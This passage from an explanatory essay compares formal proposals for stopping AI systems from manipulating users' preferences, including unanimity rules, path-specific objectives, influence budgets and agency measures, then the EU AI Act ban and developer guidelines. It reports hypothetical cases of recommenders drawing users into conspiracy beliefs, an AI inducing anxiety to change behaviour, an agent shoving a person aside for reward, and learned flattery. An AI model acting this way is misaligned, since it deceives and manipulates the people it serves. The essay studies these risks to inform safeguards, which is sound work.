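EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ.

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total score when a person in state θ judges the whole course of events. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be made better for one self without becoming worse for another.

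Over three steps, the sceptical Bob scores inaction at 30 and a single showing of conspiracy content at −100 + 10 + 10 = −80, so his objection alone blocks the content. The believer scores inaction at −300 but can't block it, because the rule compares every policy with inaction, and inaction can't score below itself. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so her AI trainer must leave her on the couch.

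The table shows how the rules treat these two and Derek, the would-be poet who would hate being one.

| Rule | Bob, now a sceptic | Diana, now tired | Derek, not yet a poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score by the preferences he or she would have had | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Push him into poetry |
| Forbid any departure from the baseline | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Leave him alone |
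| Privilege the self that influence would produce | Show conspiracy content | Nudge her to exercise | Leave him alone |
| Require unanimity | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Leave him alone |

The unanimity rule often permits only inaction, because an objection from any one version of a person, current or reachable, is enough to block an action. Suppose a pupil scores an algebra lesson at −2 and an hour off at 0, but would score the lesson at 5 if she came to enjoy algebra. The rule blocks the lesson because she objects to it now. If she wanted to pass an exam and scored the lesson at 1, the tutor could go ahead, provided no other version of her that she could become objected. The rule therefore works rather like a requirement of consent. It suits an adult who has sought therapy better than it suits a child, or a patient who is convinced, because of depression, that nothing will help.

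The rule might leave even a willing patient untreated, because it counts every state of mind that some policy could produce, including policies nobody would choose. If a malicious chatbot could make the patient cherish his depression, that hypothetical version of him could also veto treatment. A system with more power over people would therefore have to satisfy more potential objectors, and might be able to do less good.

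Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious. They suggest that developers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system at all when no action is unambiguously good. This is a good answer for a recommender nobody needs, but not for a therapist. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule makes alignment trivial unless developers add some way of evaluating preference changes.

The rule can also be too permissive. Carroll and colleagues apply it to five examples, and it allows something other than the default in only one. In that example, a man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores his situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an AI system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. His original self scores drinking two units at 0. His anxious self scores it at −5, but would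 score drinking one unit even lower. Because every version of him prefers two units to one, the rule permits the AI system to make him anxious, even though the score he gives his situation at the time falls from −1 to −5. The rule compares the two amounts of water from the point of view of each version of him, but it doesn't compare being calm with being anxious.

### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the system's reason to influence people instead of limiting the influence itself. They divide the world into a robust part and a "delicate" part. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, as a person's political beliefs may be. The system then chooses the action *a* that maximises

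E[U(a, π, Z_ā)],

where U is the total reward, π is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards, and Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed after a default action ā. The system gets credit for what its action achieves by other routes, but none for what it achieves by changing Z.

In one illustration, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary learner pushes him into the river and collects 10. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent values each plan as if he would stay on the path. Pushing him then gains it nothing, so it goes the long way. If he ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to his actual position.

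Designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating what would happen under a policy they trust, assuming some rule for how preferences normally drift, or pretending that preferences stay as they are. When decisions have effects over several steps, experiments alone can't reveal the quantity designers need, so they must rely on simulations or further assumptions.

If Bob's state of mind counts as delicate, the system leaves him alone while he is a sceptic. But the system restarts the comparison from his present state at each decision. If Bob is already a believer, the system will show him what believers like, which will keep him a believer even though the system has no incentive to do so.

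Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influences from many directions. Their own experiment used an unstable environment, in which simulated users became more interested in whatever topics a recommender showed them. All three ways of estimating the baseline reduced preference drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but a lot of drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some.

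The proposal fits the view that manipulation requires an aim. It would permit a tutor rewarded for exam results whose pupil happened to fall in love with algebra, but it would leave a therapy chatbot meant to change how a patient feels about life without a goal. The proposal looks less adequate on Klenk's view of manipulation, because the system's objective doesn't depend on whether its methods reveal reasons to people. A recommender could still choose a headline only because it gets the most clicks.

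### Budgets for influence

Kanwal and Tran think influence is unavoidable and often good, so they would ration it. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, has the system improve an estimate of the person's well-being subject to several constraints. One of them, bounded influence, compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]).

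Here d is some measure of distance, and θ now stands for preferences alone, since they model beliefs separately. The policy must satisfy two limits:

- Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, where B is the total budget for influence;
- Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step t.

Suppose we measure Finley's liking for jazz on a scale from 0 to 10, and without the feed it would stay at 2. The feed raises it to 3, then 4, then 5, where it remains. The divergences are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on. If δ is 3 and B is 10, every step is within the first limit, but the total reaches 12 at the fifth step and exceeds the budget, two steps after Finley's taste stopped changing.

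So any lasting change, however small or welcome, eventually uses up a fixed budget unless the system reverses it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports a similar problem, called offsetting, in simple simulated worlds. In one, an agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt and then, under some penalties for departing from what would otherwise have happened, puts it back. A therapy chatbot with a fixed budget might relieve a patient's depression and later have to bring it back to stay within that budget.

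The formulas have two other faults. Kanwal and Tran mean δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline. Moving Finley from 2 to 5 in one evening would be within the limit, while moving Finley from 2 to 6 over ten years would not. And because Δ compares averages, it can miss large changes. If Finley's liking started at 5 and a feed was equally likely to push it to 10 or to 0, the average would still be 5 and the measured divergence would be zero. Developers could probably fix both faults by limiting the change between one step and the next, and by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the average.

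Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, so that an AI tutor may change a pupil roughly as much as a person would. They concede that comparing a system with no intervention is wrong where someone's existing preferences involve addiction or violence. For a recommender, it isn't clear what no intervention would mean, since it has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in their clickbait example and call this choice somewhat arbitrary. A company free to choose its baseline might use last year's version of its feed, and each new version could then shift preferences by the full permitted amount again.

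Choosing the distance measure d also involves a value judgment. Suppose one system changes a single preference by 3 points and another changes five preferences by 1 point each. If d adds up the changes, the distances are 3 and 5, so the second system has had more influence. If d is the ordinary straight-line distance, they are 3 and √5 ≈ 2.2, so the first system has had more. Someone must also decide how many points of musical taste equal one point of religious conviction.

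Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the budgets open. They acknowledge that choosing them involves ethical commitments, but don't say who should choose. The person affected has the best claim to set the budget, as Franklin and colleagues' proposal for individual limits would suggest, but few people could choose a distance measure. It seems that someone who doesn't profit from the result should choose the measure, and they should do so before the system is in use, because afterwards users may judge the system by standards it has shaped.

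Their other constraints borrow from several theories of legitimacy:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values, much as Frankfurt and Watson would. The brainwashed Beth satisfies it.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person regrets the course of events at the end. Elsa satisfies it.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences should not be expected to grow.
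- Empowerment under uncertainty requires a system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want.

A rule based on epistemic integrity can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which Carroll's eight objectives couldn't do because both cases score identically. Conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs, but a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any, so the rule can stop the recommender and permit the trainer. It is less useful for Finley, whose love of jazz may involve no factual error.

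### Preserving agency directly

If the worry is that people will lose agency, a system could protect agency itself. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that it isn't enough for a system to do what people intend, since it can change their intentions. They define a person's agency at a given time as the summed value of the goals open to them,

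F = Σᵢ f(gᵢ),

where f measures how much a goal would contribute to long-term well-being and how achievable it is. This resembles Sen's and Nussbaum's approach, because it judges a change by what the person can still do and be, not by how they feel about it.

A plain sum would let a large gain in one goal make up for the complete loss of another. To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply each goal's value after the action by a factor U, which is 1 if the value has not fallen and a penalty factor ζ if it has:

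K′ = Σᵢ Uᵢ · f(gᵢ after the action).

The system then maximises expected human approval plus this quantity, summed over everyone affected. The formula doesn't work as intended. Suppose two goals are worth 5 each, and an action raises one to 12 and destroys the other. Multiplying the destroyed goal's value of 0 by any ζ still gives 0, so K′ rises from 10 to 12. A formula that penalised the size of the loss would avoid this.

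Their simulations support the general idea better. A simulated person repeatedly chose among four options that were equally rewarding in the long run. When the options' values drifted at random, the person kept choosing all four. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI adviser that recommended whichever option it thought the person valued most, and slightly raised that option's value. Each increase was only one two-hundredth the size of the random influences, but the increases all reinforced the current favourite, and over 10,000 steps a single option came to dominate. Freezing the adviser's estimate of the person's values at the start slowed this but didn't prevent it. A hard limit on how far the adviser could move any option's value preserved the choices better, as one would expect.

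Something similar might happen if an assistant kept suggesting jazz because Daniel had liked it last week. But having fewer live options isn't always a loss of agency. Someone who marries or trains for years as a surgeon gives up other possible lives, but often exercises agency in doing so. The formula counts only goals that promote well-being, so somebody must decide which goals those are. If a system made that decision for everyone, it might protect people's options while taking over one of the most important judgments they make.

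Mitelut and colleagues accept that nobody could compute the long-term effects of each action on everyone's agency, and that trying would make AI systems slower and more expensive. As a stopgap, they suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That would rule out enslaving or silencing people, but the declaration offers little guidance on a feed that gradually narrows someone's interests.

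### The European ban and a right against manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group, according to the text quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The practice must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", as the law firm Wiggin notes. The ban applies only when all of these conditions are met, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out.

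The article therefore combines a test of method with a test of harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the article's purpose as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions, but a loss of autonomy isn't enough to violate it. A feed that used thoroughly manipulative methods to give Finley a harmless obsession would probably be lawful under this article. The article also concerns distorted behaviour, and a changed preference may not affect behaviour for years. Bob's recommender might be covered if it deceived him and he then refused medical treatment. But if it only selected sincere writing by real conspiracy theorists, a regulator would have to show that the selection itself was manipulative.

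The words "or the effect" mean that the rule can cover distortion nobody intended, including distortion caused by algorithms that were not designed to manipulate. The word "purposefully" makes such cases harder to cover, because an engagement algorithm may have found its technique by trial and error.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur that also stresses case-by-case assessment. National authorities enforce the ban, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover (Pingen, 2025). The European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

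Sunstein argued in 2025 for a moral right not to be manipulated, which would apply to officials as well as companies. He is more hesitant about a general legal right, because manipulation is so hard to define that a law against it could be vague and too broad. He would start by banning particular practices, because he sees some manipulators as in effect thieves. The comparison with theft fits hidden fees well, since the victim loses money she didn't knowingly agree to spend, but it fits lasting changes in preferences less well, since a person who has come to want a product pays for it willingly.

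### What developers tell their systems

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Both rules judge the method of influence, and the second resembles Noggle's ideal that emotions should suit the situation. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, which is close to the theory that manipulation is hidden influence. When users come to rely on Claude, the constitution's test is whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. This endorsement test is weakest where the reliance has changed how they reflect.

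OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, puts more weight on the source of the influence. The assistant must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. The ban on selective emphasis would cover Anna, who left out the facts about fetal development that Bob would have counted against her. But these rules may not cover a system that learned to flatter because raters rewarded flattery, since it may have no agenda. The Model Spec has a separate rule against sycophancy for such cases.

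Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The threshold determines when the company must consider extra safeguards, but it doesn't limit what a model may do to one user in one conversation. Finley's love of jazz would fall far below the threshold, and so would Bob's conversion unless the same model could convert a great many people like him.
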